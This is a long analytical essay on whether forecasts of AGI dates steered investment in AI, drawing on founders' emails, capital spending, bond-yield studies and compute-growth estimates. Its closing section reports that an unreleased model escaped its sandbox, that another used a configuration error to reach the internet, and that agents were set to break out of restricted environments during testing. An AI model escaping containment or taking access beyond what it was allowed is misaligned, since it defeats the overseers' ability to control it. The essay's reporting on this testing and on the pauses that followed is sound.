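But a compute curve can't give a date without a value for R, which nobody knows. Genewein himself says that larger models face shortages of good data, diminishing returns and limits on physical infrastructure, and that AI may need new methods. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis thought in April that researchers still had to get AI to learn continuously from experience, remember reliably and reason without basic mistakes. More computing power may help with all of these problems, but the curve doesn't show when anyone will solve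 them.

The forecasts are also less independent than they look, because executives at rival companies study the same published results, hire from one another and buy much the same chips. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" was two to three years away, he was drawing on much the same evidence as Hassabis. As Free Press Journal says, agreement on a number doesn't prove it right. Still, shared evidence is a better reason to agree than copying, and a date copied from a 1999 forecast would not have moved as Hassabis's did.

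### Five years away

If forecasters habitually name round numbers of years, the predicted wait for AGI would stay the same while the predicted date moved later. Musk's forecasts fit this pattern very well. In both 2024 and December 2025, he expected AGI the following year. He also said in 2024 that AI would probably "exceed all humans in 5 years", which points to 2029. By December 2025, according to Business Chief, he was confident this would happen by 2030, so the wait was still about five years.

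Hassabis and Huang don't fit this pattern. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the near end of Hassabis's range moved three years closer and the far end moved seven. Huang said in March 2024 that AGI was five years away, then declared in September 2026 that it had arrived, though he may have been using an easier definition by then.

Habit probably accounts for part of the apparent agreement on 2029. People like to say "five years", and many of the statements now being collected date from 2024, when five years meant 2029. A researcher could test this by asking one group for a calendar year and a similar group for a number of years. If the first group's answers bunched at 2030 and 2035 and the second group's at five and ten years, the bunching would come from a preference for round numbers rather than from what people know about AI.

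### Dates that suit investors

Someone raising money has a reason to promise results before investors want their money back. Investors in a ten-year venture fund would want results by 2029 if the fund started in 2019, but by 2034 if it started in 2024. Fundraisers therefore have an incentive to name a date within the next several years, but not 2029 in particular.

In the Stanford transcript that McDowell published, Hassabis says that some of his peers are "way too certain" and that some of the messaging may have ulterior motives, such as raising money. Wadhwa and Marcus made a similar charge against Musk in 2022, arguing that exaggerated claims about AI might divert attention from the problems with Tesla's self-driving software. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, says that many people see OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent disclosures of safety incidents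 as marketing before the companies sell shares to the public. These are all suspicions about motives, and the last concerns incidents rather than forecast dates.

Wanting people to prepare is another reason, besides money, to sound urgent. Hassabis admitted to Axios that he had chosen some terms that were "a little bit provocative", partly to get governments and economists to prepare. He was talking about his wording, not his dates, but the same motive could also favour earlier dates.

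Incentives could explain why company leaders give much earlier dates than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. But people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to start or join an AI company, and the experts answered a question with a demanding definition. The companies' private forecasts would help separate these causes, as would evidence on whether people change their dates after they leave the companies.

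Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had already left OpenAI when he bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage gives $20,000 to charity if it can't, and Marcus gives $2,000 if it can. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. He accepted them to show how confident he was in views he had already stated, so in his case, at least, the optimism doesn't seem to have depended on working for a company that sells AI.

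## Did the money follow the forecasts or the results?

The money mostly followed the results. It has come into AI in waves, each beginning after researchers got something to work or a rival acted. Legg's and Kurzweil's dates hardly changed throughout. But the dates could still have mattered indirectly, because people who believed AGI was near founded some of the laboratories whose results attracted everyone else's money.

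### What came before each wave

| What happened first | Money that followed |
|---|---|
| 2012: AlexNet beats other image-recognition programs | Google buys Hinton's company in 2013 and DeepMind in 2014 |
| 2014: Google buys DeepMind | OpenAI's founders announce a $1 billion commitment in December 2015 and raise roughly $135 million in donations |
| 2017–2019: OpenAI estimates that AGI needs billions of dollars a year, and trains the language model GPT-2 | Microsoft invests in OpenAI in 2019 |
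| January 2020: OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws | OpenAI trains GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 |
| November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta reach about $410 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 |
| 2025: OpenAI's annualised revenue passes $20 billion | The same four companies plan about $725 billion for 2026 |

Capital expenditure is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The two totals come from a 2026 Tom's Hardware report, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The totals include spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

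Kurzweil had been predicting AGI by 2029 for 13 years when AlexNet appeared, and for 23 when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Because his date stayed the same, it can't by itself explain why spending surged when it did. If his date caused the surges, something must have made many more people believe it at those moments, and the obvious candidates are AlexNet and ChatGPT.

The approach of a fixed forecast date could explain some of the background rise in spending, but not the timing of the waves. An investor who was sure of a payoff in 2029 and discounted future money at 30% a year would have valued that payoff 30% more highly each year. If spending rose in proportion, it would have climbed steadily, without a jump after AlexNet or ChatGPT. It would also have climbed more slowly than it did, since the four companies planned to spend 77% more in 2026 than in 2025.

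Belief in AGI could also have made people react more strongly to the same result. Someone who expected AGI by a certain date could see AlexNet as a sign that AI was on schedule, rather than just a better way to sort photographs. But Zuckerberg, who by Hassabis's account was sceptical of AGI, offered more for DeepMind than Google did.

The scaling laws gave investors a much more useful forecast than a year for AGI. OpenAI's researchers found that a language model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as they increased the model's size, its data and the computing power they used to train it. For computing power C, with enough data and a large enough model, the error was roughly proportional to

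C^(−0.05)

so ten times the computing power multiplied the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. A company could use this curve to estimate what a larger training run would achieve before paying for it, and it could check the estimate within months. The curve didn't show how low the error had to go before a model counted as AGI. It did show that more money would reliably buy a better model, which neither Legg nor Kurzweil had been able to demonstrate.

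### OpenAI and the fear of DeepMind

OpenAI is the best test of the indirect effect, because we can read what its founders wrote to one another at the time. Many of their emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, and OpenAI published some itself. Each side had an interest in which emails came out, but the emails are still better evidence than what people remembered years later.

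In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He didn't name a year. His argument depended on AGI being close enough to worry about, but it would have been much the same whether he expected AGI in 2025 or 2045.

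In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its chance of success was rising every year. He thought the chance would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. This is close to the early end of Legg's 2011 forecast, which gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018. Musk had invested in DeepMind, so he might have picked up the figure from someone there. But he cited DeepMind's resources, not a trend in computing, and he may have been guessing.

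The founders also tried to make one claim come true by announcing it. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion instead "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit ended up with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent". Researchers are more likely to join a laboratory that looks well funded, and having good researchers helps a laboratory raise money. The claim was self-fulfilling in that sense, but it was about OpenAI's budget and had nothing to do with the 2028 or 2029 forecasts.

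Rivalry started to push up costs before OpenAI launched. On the morning of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to everyone he had hired. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the founders soon raised it by $100,000. Two groups wanted the same few people, and that was enough to drive this spending whether or not anyone agreed on when AGI would arrive.

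OpenAI's own forecast helped it decide how much money to raise. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, its research director and one of AlexNet's three creators, sent Musk and Brockman an email on "the business of building AGI". He expected deep learning hardware to get ten times faster each year for four or five years. He thought that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected finding the algorithm to take another two to four years of experiments. Together, these estimates imply AGI in about 2023 to 2025, several years before either Legg's date or Kurzweil's.

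Like them, Sutskever began with a hardware curve and assumed that the algorithms would follow. But he based his reasoning on the previous five years of results, which he thought had shown that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks were right and had only lacked fast enough computers. He was also too optimistic in places, expecting researchers to solve robotics completely within three years. He used the forecast to argue for large amounts of capital and expected the need for funding to grow in "lockstep with increased magnitude of results".

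OpenAI says that in early 2017 it began estimating how much computing AGI might need, and concluded that it would have to raise billions of dollars a year. It couldn't get that much from donations, so the founders discussed setting up a company that could take investment. Musk wanted majority ownership and control, the talks failed, and he left in February 2018, saying that OpenAI's chance of success was zero. That December he told the others that they needed billions per year immediately "or forget it". Microsoft invested the following year.

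The trial didn't settle whose account of these events is right. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk, who had put in $38 million, had sued too late. The judge accepted that finding and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reports that she also dismissed his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its charitable purpose.

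Legg's date is therefore only loosely connected to OpenAI, through DeepMind and Musk's fear of it. Without DeepMind, Google would still have had Hinton and the Brain team, and Altman had named Google in his email. Musk had also fallen out with Page, who thought it was prejudiced to worry about machines replacing humans. Altman would probably still have wanted a rival to Google, but he might have found it much harder to get Musk's name and money.

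### Research that owed little to either date

The laboratories that believers founded relied heavily on work by people who had no date for AGI in mind. Hinton had been studying neural networks for decades when he and his students built AlexNet, which they trained on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Legg had cited the speed of such cards as evidence in his 2009 post, so the chips influenced his forecast rather than the reverse.

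OpenAI then built its GPT models on Google's transformer. Google also had most of the hardware. In his 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for its Go program. These are a competitor's guesses, but they suggest that DeepMind, which was founded to build AGI, was renting computers from a team that Google had set up before it bought DeepMind.

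Legg's forecast of AGI by 2028 evidently didn't guide DeepMind's choice of which experiments to fund. If it had, we would expect DeepMind to have been the first company to bet on very large language models, because Legg had been reasoning from the growth of computing power since before the company existed. Instead, DeepMind underestimated the scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind OpenAI for a while.

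OpenAI added a willingness to spend a lot on one approach and then release the product quickly. Google had conversational models too, but it had a profitable search engine to protect. OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT partly because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. That suggests another company would have released a popular chatbot before long. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so this episode doesn't show what would have happened without the people who believed in AGI.

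The reply about early believers is therefore partly right. They ran the laboratory that released ChatGPT, which drew in far more money than any forecast had. But they needed academic research, cheap chips and Google's inventions to build it, and those would have existed without the 2028 or 2029 forecast.

### What bond investors expected

Venture capitalists and technology executives are a small group. Interest rates give some idea of what investors in general expect, because anyone who seriously believed in AGI by 2029 should save differently.

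Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain why. They consider "transformative" AI, which either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or kills everyone. People who expect to be very rich soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savings available, borrowers have to pay more, so either belief should push up real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, gives the size of the effect:

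r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate by 28 percentage points. A yearly risk of extinction simply adds to r.

To test whether growth expectations affect interest rates, they used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The observations overlap and only show a correlation, but the relationship also held when they used surveys of inflation forecasts from 89 countries. They preferred interest rates to share prices because AI could raise or lower share prices. It might increase profits, but extinction would make shares worthless, and higher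 interest rates make future profits worth less today.

In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong. Rates have risen since. In the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He said this was still within historical norms and far below what rates would be if markets believed what people in San Francisco believe about AI.

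The 30-year rate is quite a blunt instrument for this, though. Suppose investors think there is a probability p that AI will make a bond's payment worthless to them before it arrives, through either extinction or unlimited abundance, and that otherwise life goes on as normal. The bond is then worth only 1 − p of its old price. If it pays out in T years, its yearly interest rate rises by about

−ln(1 − p) / T

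At even odds, that adds 2.3 percentage points to the rate on a 30-year bond, 6.9 points on a ten-year bond and 13.9 points on a five-year bond. If the 30-year rate would otherwise have been 1%, a rate of 2.75% is compatible with a probability of about 41%. The 41% isn't an estimate of what investors believe, because Halperin has a better explanation for most of the rise: central banks have been fighting inflation. But a 30-year rate of 2.75% is much stronger evidence against near-certainty than against a substantial chance. Rates on five-year and ten-year bonds are a stricter test of a date like 2029, and Halperin also sees no sign in markets of transformative AI over the next five or ten years.

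Low interest rates also don't contradict Legg's forecast. An agent that can do what most people can do might take years to raise growth to 5%, let alone 30%, so investors could accept his date without expecting explosive growth.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured how yields on US government bonds, the interest rates investors earn on them, changed around major AI model releases. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It uses windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release.

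Many other things move bond yields, so the researchers needed to know how often a change of the same size would happen by chance. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times, each time with random dates from the same years. They also used Metaculus forecasts to sort the releases into two groups. The median date for general AI had moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13.

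Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the releases that coincided with earlier forecasts. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates would produce a change as large as that group's less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one. A second test, which shifts the whole history of yields forwards and backwards in time, gave 3% and 12%. Yields did not clearly change around the other 13 releases. Leaving out any three dates did not change the direction of the result for the 17 releases, though it sometimes made the result statistically insignificant.

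This is decent evidence that bond investors care about AI progress, but yields fell, and under the theory good news about AI should have raised them. On a simple reading, each release led investors to lower either their forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 points, which is odd if AI is progressing faster.

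Economists have offered other explanations for the falling yields. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, in whose model growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. This could happen if the gains go mainly to shareholders, while the people whose savings set the price of safe bonds expect to do worse. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields mean investors expect less growth. Their related research suggests that AI could improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. But if that were the main reason yields fell, the cost of insuring against an American default should have fallen too, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in it.

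A follow-up by Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of models whose weights companies kept private, but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Until economists can explain why yields moved in these directions, it would be rash to infer any particular AGI date from the changes.

Investors responded and Metaculus forecasters changed their minds around the dates when companies released models. So when forecasts and investment move together, both may be responses to the same results. However, Nvidia's share price showed no lasting reaction to the releases, even though Nvidia sells chips to several of the companies. Shareholders may have already expected the improvements, or the price may be too volatile for 30 release dates to reveal an effect.

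Nobody seems to have run the opposite test and measured what happens to prices when a well-known person announces a new AGI date without a new product. The closest thing is a February 2026 essay by a firm called Citrini. Written as a memo from June 2028, it imagined AI replacing office workers until nobody had enough income to buy what companies made. The essay spread widely, and some people blamed it for a fall in the stock market. If they were right, a story about 2028 can move prices without any new result, but this one frightened investors and didn't bring AI companies any money.

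### Revenue as a rival motive

A company can spend heavily on AI without believing in AGI if its customers keep buying more. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). It had more than tripled by September 2026, according to unnamed sources in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Anthropic's was above $65 billion in August 2026, according to a single source in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. Annualised revenue scales up a recent month or so to a full year, so a fast-growing company's figure is higher than its sales over the last twelve months.

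If both recent figures are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year. The four large firms plan to spend $725 billion in 2026, more than five times as much. Data centres last for years, so it's fairer to spread that spending over several. Over five years it is $145 billion a year, which is close to the two companies' revenue. But revenue isn't profit, and the four firms will presumably build more in 2027. On the other hand, they have other customers for their computers.

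Sales on this scale could justify a lot of the spending if they keep growing. Expecting that growth is also a forecast, but of next year's customers rather than of AGI's arrival. On the Mercatus podcast, Halperin thought it quite plausible that AI would be like the internet boom of the late 1990s, in that AI companies would earn a great deal and economic growth would rise but stay far below 30% a year. An executive who expected that outcome could still decide to order a data centre.

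Revenue can't explain the earliest funding, however. DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015 had nothing to sell, so their backers were paying for a goal, for the people involved, or for protection against someone else reaching the goal first. These sums were tiny by later standards, and the roughly $135 million donated to OpenAI would cover less than two hours of the four firms' planned spending for 2026. Belief in AGI mattered most when the field had little money, because companies had other reasons to spend by the time budgets were large.

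If optimistic forecasts encouraged the technology companies' spending, that spending is not independent evidence that AGI is close. Andrews and Farboodi mention a study by Wachter and Wachter (2026), who argue that the spending implies high expectations of economic growth, though with a lot of uncertainty. Part of their evidence is the industry's own forecasts.

### The charge of inevitability

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of AGI matters more than any date. In 2025 it wrote that companies constantly claim AGI is months or weeks away, and that these claims are central to their "sales pitch for investment". The institute says the talk also adds a "veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. This helps the few firms that already control the data and computers, and gives governments an excuse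 to do nothing about the harm existing systems cause. The institute thinks warnings about extinction have much the same effect, since they also make AI look all-powerful.

Altman's first email to Musk fits this description well. He claimed that nobody could stop AI and concluded that they should build it. The email was private, so he wasn't performing for the public, but he hoped to get a billionaire involved. He could easily have believed the argument and also found it useful.

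An argument like his can become true because people believe it, even if no one lies. Suppose three companies would each prefer to go slowly, but each believes the other two will build AGI whatever it does. Each then has a reason to go faster, and all three soon have good evidence that the others won't stop. In Palacio-Vera's terms, they are trackers. No one in particular started the belief they share, and it has the same effect if one of them expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2035.

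The best reply is that people have been promising human-level AI since the 1950s, and promises alone have never sustained funding for long. The institute's own example supports this. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised general advances in AI and played on fears of Japan. That was enough to start the programme, but it failed even by its own standards. The current boom has lasted because the models improved and people paid to use them. A firm that pays for an AI system to write software doesn't need to believe in AGI. Most of the revenue described above also arrived after the institute made its case.

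That reply works much better for investors than for governments. Revenue shows that customers want the product, not whether officials could have regulated the industry more strictly. The institute says that both the Biden and Trump administrations tried to push American companies ahead in a race to AGI. They might have done so anyway, to help a large industry and keep ahead of China. But an official who agrees with Altman that AI is almost impossible to stop has little reason to find out whether he is right.

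## How many years could the forecasts have moved the arrival of AGI?

If belief in early AGI brought money into AI, it probably also made AGI arrive sooner. By rough calculation, the shift is between a few months and several years. It depends mainly on how much of the growth in spending came from that belief, which nobody has measured.

### Where the progress came from

AI developers can get a better model by spending more on training, buying chips that do more work per dollar, or improving their algorithms and data. Spending and chip prices determine training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Effective compute also includes the gain from better algorithms.

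The research institute Epoch AI estimates most of these quantities. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and the cost of training them about 3.5x a year. Individual companies' total computing bills have grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

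Chips have improved much more slowly. In Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The growth rate was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's earlier *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave a lower figure. The estimate below uses 1.4x a year, which lies between the two and fits the cost figure, since 5 divided by 1.4 is about 3.6.

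Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of it, ranging from 3x to 4x a year. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), in which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance fell by 5x to 10x a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about 3x a year to algorithms.

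Other estimates vary widely. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10x, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16x to 60x, but that is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability someone else has already reached. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives about 1.6x with the data and model size held fixed. A rate of 3x is a reasonable starting point.

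### A worked estimate

The three growth rates multiply, so their logarithms add.

| Source of progress | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.6x | 1.27 | 47% |
| Hardware per dollar | 1.4x | 0.34 | 12% |
| Algorithms | 3x | 1.10 | 41% |
| Effective compute | 15x | 2.71 | 100% |

Now apply these rates to the 14 years from 2012, when AlexNet appeared, to 2026. (This stretches Epoch AI's 5x back eight years before its data for language models begin.) The logarithm of effective compute grows by 14 × 2.71, or 37.9. Dividing 37.9 by a slower yearly rate gives the time that the same progress would have taken:

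- with no growth in spending, 37.9 / (0.34 + 1.10) ≈ 26 years;
- with half of the growth in spending, 37.9 / (2.71 − 0.64) ≈ 18.3 years;
- with nine-tenths of it, 37.9 / (2.71 − 0.13) ≈ 14.7 years.

If belief in the dates caused half of the growth in spending, measured in logarithms, the delay without it would have been about 4 years. If it caused a tenth, the delay would have been about 8 months. Both shares are assumptions. Half looks far too high for Legg's and Kurzweil's dates alone, since investors mostly responded to results and rivals, but it is less implausible for belief in AGI generally.

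For other periods, let f be the share of spending growth that belief caused and w the share of all progress that spending supplied, which is 0.47 here. Then T years of progress would have taken longer by

T × fw / (1 − fw)

If AGI arrives in 2028, after 16 years at these rates, then without the forecasts it would have arrived about five years later if f is a half, and nine or ten months later if f is a tenth. Legg's 2009 range ran to 2036, so it would include either date. But a five-year delay would take AGI well past Kurzweil's 2029 deadline.

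The 26-year figure is too extreme to be a plausible history of AI without the forecasts. At 3.6x a year, the cost of the largest training run grows about 55-million-fold in 14 years. If running AlexNet's two graphics cards cost $20 (an invented figure), the largest run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026. If spending had stayed flat instead, nobody in the world would have spent more than $20 on training a neural network since 2012. Universities would have spent more than that regardless of what they thought of AGI.

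Belief probably mattered most in the middle of this period, when training had become too expensive for most universities but AI companies still had little revenue. In the $20 example, the cost of the largest run passes $100,000 in late 2018 and $20 million in late 2022, around the release of ChatGPT. Suppose that only believers would have paid for that increase. Hardware and algorithms would then have had to supply the missing factor of 200 by themselves, and at 4.2x a year (1.4 × 3) this takes

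log 200 / log 4.2 ≈ 3.7 years

That is close to the delay when f is one half, but it comes from a more specific scenario. It is also an upper limit on the delay in that scenario, because Google had the transformer and plenty of chips and might well have trained a large model before the 3.7 years were up.

### What would have happened to the algorithms?

All of these figures assume that researchers would have improved algorithms just as fast with less money. Progress would probably have been slower, because researchers need salaries and their experiments need chips. Epoch AI, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, concluded that future progress in both compute and algorithms depends on how fast investment grows.

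Much of the measured progress in algorithms may also be progress in data, which costs money. Developers used to train models on raw text from the web, and now use heavily filtered text and examples that other models have written. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI.

Some algorithms also bring much larger gains to people with big computing budgets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues re-examined an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. Further experiments suggested that much of the rest came from a few innovations whose benefits grow with compute.

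The transformer is the main example. Gundlach and his colleagues compared it with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and found it 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. If that trend continues, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6. So if compute grew fivefold a year, the measured gain from algorithms would roughly double each year, even if nobody invented anything new.

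That leaves only about 1.5x of the 3x yearly gain from algorithms for everything else. If spending stayed flat, cheaper chips would still let training runs grow by 1.4x a year, which would bring the gain from algorithms back up to about 1.8x. This calculation is rough because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, while Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4.

The table below assumes slower algorithmic progress in the counterfactual. The actual rate stays at 3x, and the first column gives what the rate would have been if spending had not grown at all. Smaller cuts in spending slow progress in proportion.

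| Algorithmic gain per year with flat spending | Time needed with flat spending | Delay if belief caused half of spending growth | Delay if belief caused a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 26 years | 4.3 years | 8 months |
| 2x | 37 years | 6.3 years | 11 months |
| 1.6x | 47 years | 7.6 years | 13 months |

Money therefore matters more than the simple split implies, and the delays could be at least 50% longer. But if algorithms improve 10x a year, and would do so regardless of budgets, the delays shrink to 2.7 years and less than six months. The second condition is doubtful, because the case for 10x relies heavily on better data and larger training runs.

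Spending may affect hardware too. A larger market gives chip designers a reason to invest more, but a sudden rush of buyers can keep prices high. Performance per dollar hardly improved in the year and a half after ChatGPT came out, when demand was surging. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

### Does AGI need a fixed amount of compute?

The estimate assumes that AGI arrives once effective compute reaches some unspecified level. If AGI instead depends on a missing idea, the forecasts may not have brought it much closer. The extra money would still have paid for more researchers to look for the idea, but a hundred times as many researchers won't necessarily find it a hundred times as fast. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that compute is the limit would roughly halve the expected delays.

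A fixed threshold also leaves out AI's contribution to research. METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems' abilities, recently examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

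If research keeps speeding up in this way, the delay eventually stops growing. Suppose AI begins doing most AI research four years later in one history than in another. If the remaining steps take eighteen months in both, AGI also arrives four years later in the slower history. Under the formula above, the gap would keep growing during those eighteen months.

Growth could also slow before AGI arrives. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year. Training runs can grow 5x a year only temporarily, by using a larger share of those chips or running for longer. If spending grew more slowly, there would be less growth for belief in AGI to speed up.

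### The hardware Legg and Kurzweil expected

Kurzweil's price curve left out any growth in budgets. He expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing, 2 × 10^16 operations per second, in the early 2020s. Epoch AI's chip data allow a rough check. By the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations by the number of bits in each. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second, less than 1/200 of what he expected.

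At 49% a year, closing the gap would take another 13 or 14 years. The comparison isn't exact, because Nvidia has high profit margins and some other companies' chips offer more performance per dollar. But even the best chip in Epoch AI's data by that measure, Google's TPU v6e, is only about 2.6 times better than the average.

Companies still got far more than one brain's worth of computing power by spending far more than $1,000. Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has about as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the 2025 price of $26,000 each, those chips would cost $39 billion. Kurzweil could be right about 2029 even though his price curve was too optimistic, because companies spent enough to make up the difference.

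Legg's curve came closer to allowing for this, since supercomputers improve partly because chips get cheaper and partly because governments pay for bigger machines. But his projection for the 2020s works out to only around 1.6x a year. Over ten years, that compounds to a factor of about 100, compared with almost ten million at 5x a year.

Training compute could grow so much faster than supercomputer performance because AI researchers started with far less computing power. In 2012 they were using two graphics cards, and they later moved on to whole data centres. In his 2009 Halloween talk, Legg correctly expected promising results to come before big machines, but he imagined owners lending out existing supercomputers rather than companies building new ones for the purpose.

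Neither man seems to have predicted training budgets on today's scale, although Legg later recalled expecting better algorithms to attract investment. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so Colossus 2 can perform about 1.5 × 10^21, well above the 10^20 that Legg expected before 2030. The real gap is smaller, because his supercomputer figures were for 64-bit numbers, which AI chips process much more slowly. By his own test, AGI hadn't arrived by December 2025, even though in 2009 he had considered the hardware problem more or less solved.

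He had therefore underestimated both how much computing AGI would need and how much people would be willing to buy. These errors shift his date in opposite directions, which helps explain why 2028 still looks reasonable. If his forecast helped bring in some of the money, it also helped offset his underestimate of the computing needed.

### Forecasts as a brake

The expectation that AGI is coming has also led people to try to slow it down. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the progress he had seen convinced him to join the field in 2014, and that by 2016 he was working on AI's risks. That work would have been much less urgent if he had expected powerful AI to take a century, but it didn't require him to expect it by any particular date.

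*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. The signatories' reason was that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". This is a forecast, but the signatories gave no year for AGI and could base the forecast on what they saw at work.

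One signatory, John Schulman, wrote that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that AI developers may need to coordinate. He has a good point, since companies that race only because their rivals do might slow down if they had reason to expect their rivals to do the same.

The companies' leaders soon joined in. Amodei published his first essay calling for a slower pace on 12 September, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But endorsing it required little of the laboratories. Eleven weeks later there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026).

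OpenAI paused training in response to incidents involving its models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios reported at the time that part of this pause lasted two weeks. In September another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

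During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI would have had to fix those flaws no matter when it expected AGI. But its expectations may have made the pause longer, because a company that regarded its models as harmless chatbots might have corrected the configuration error and resumed training the same day.

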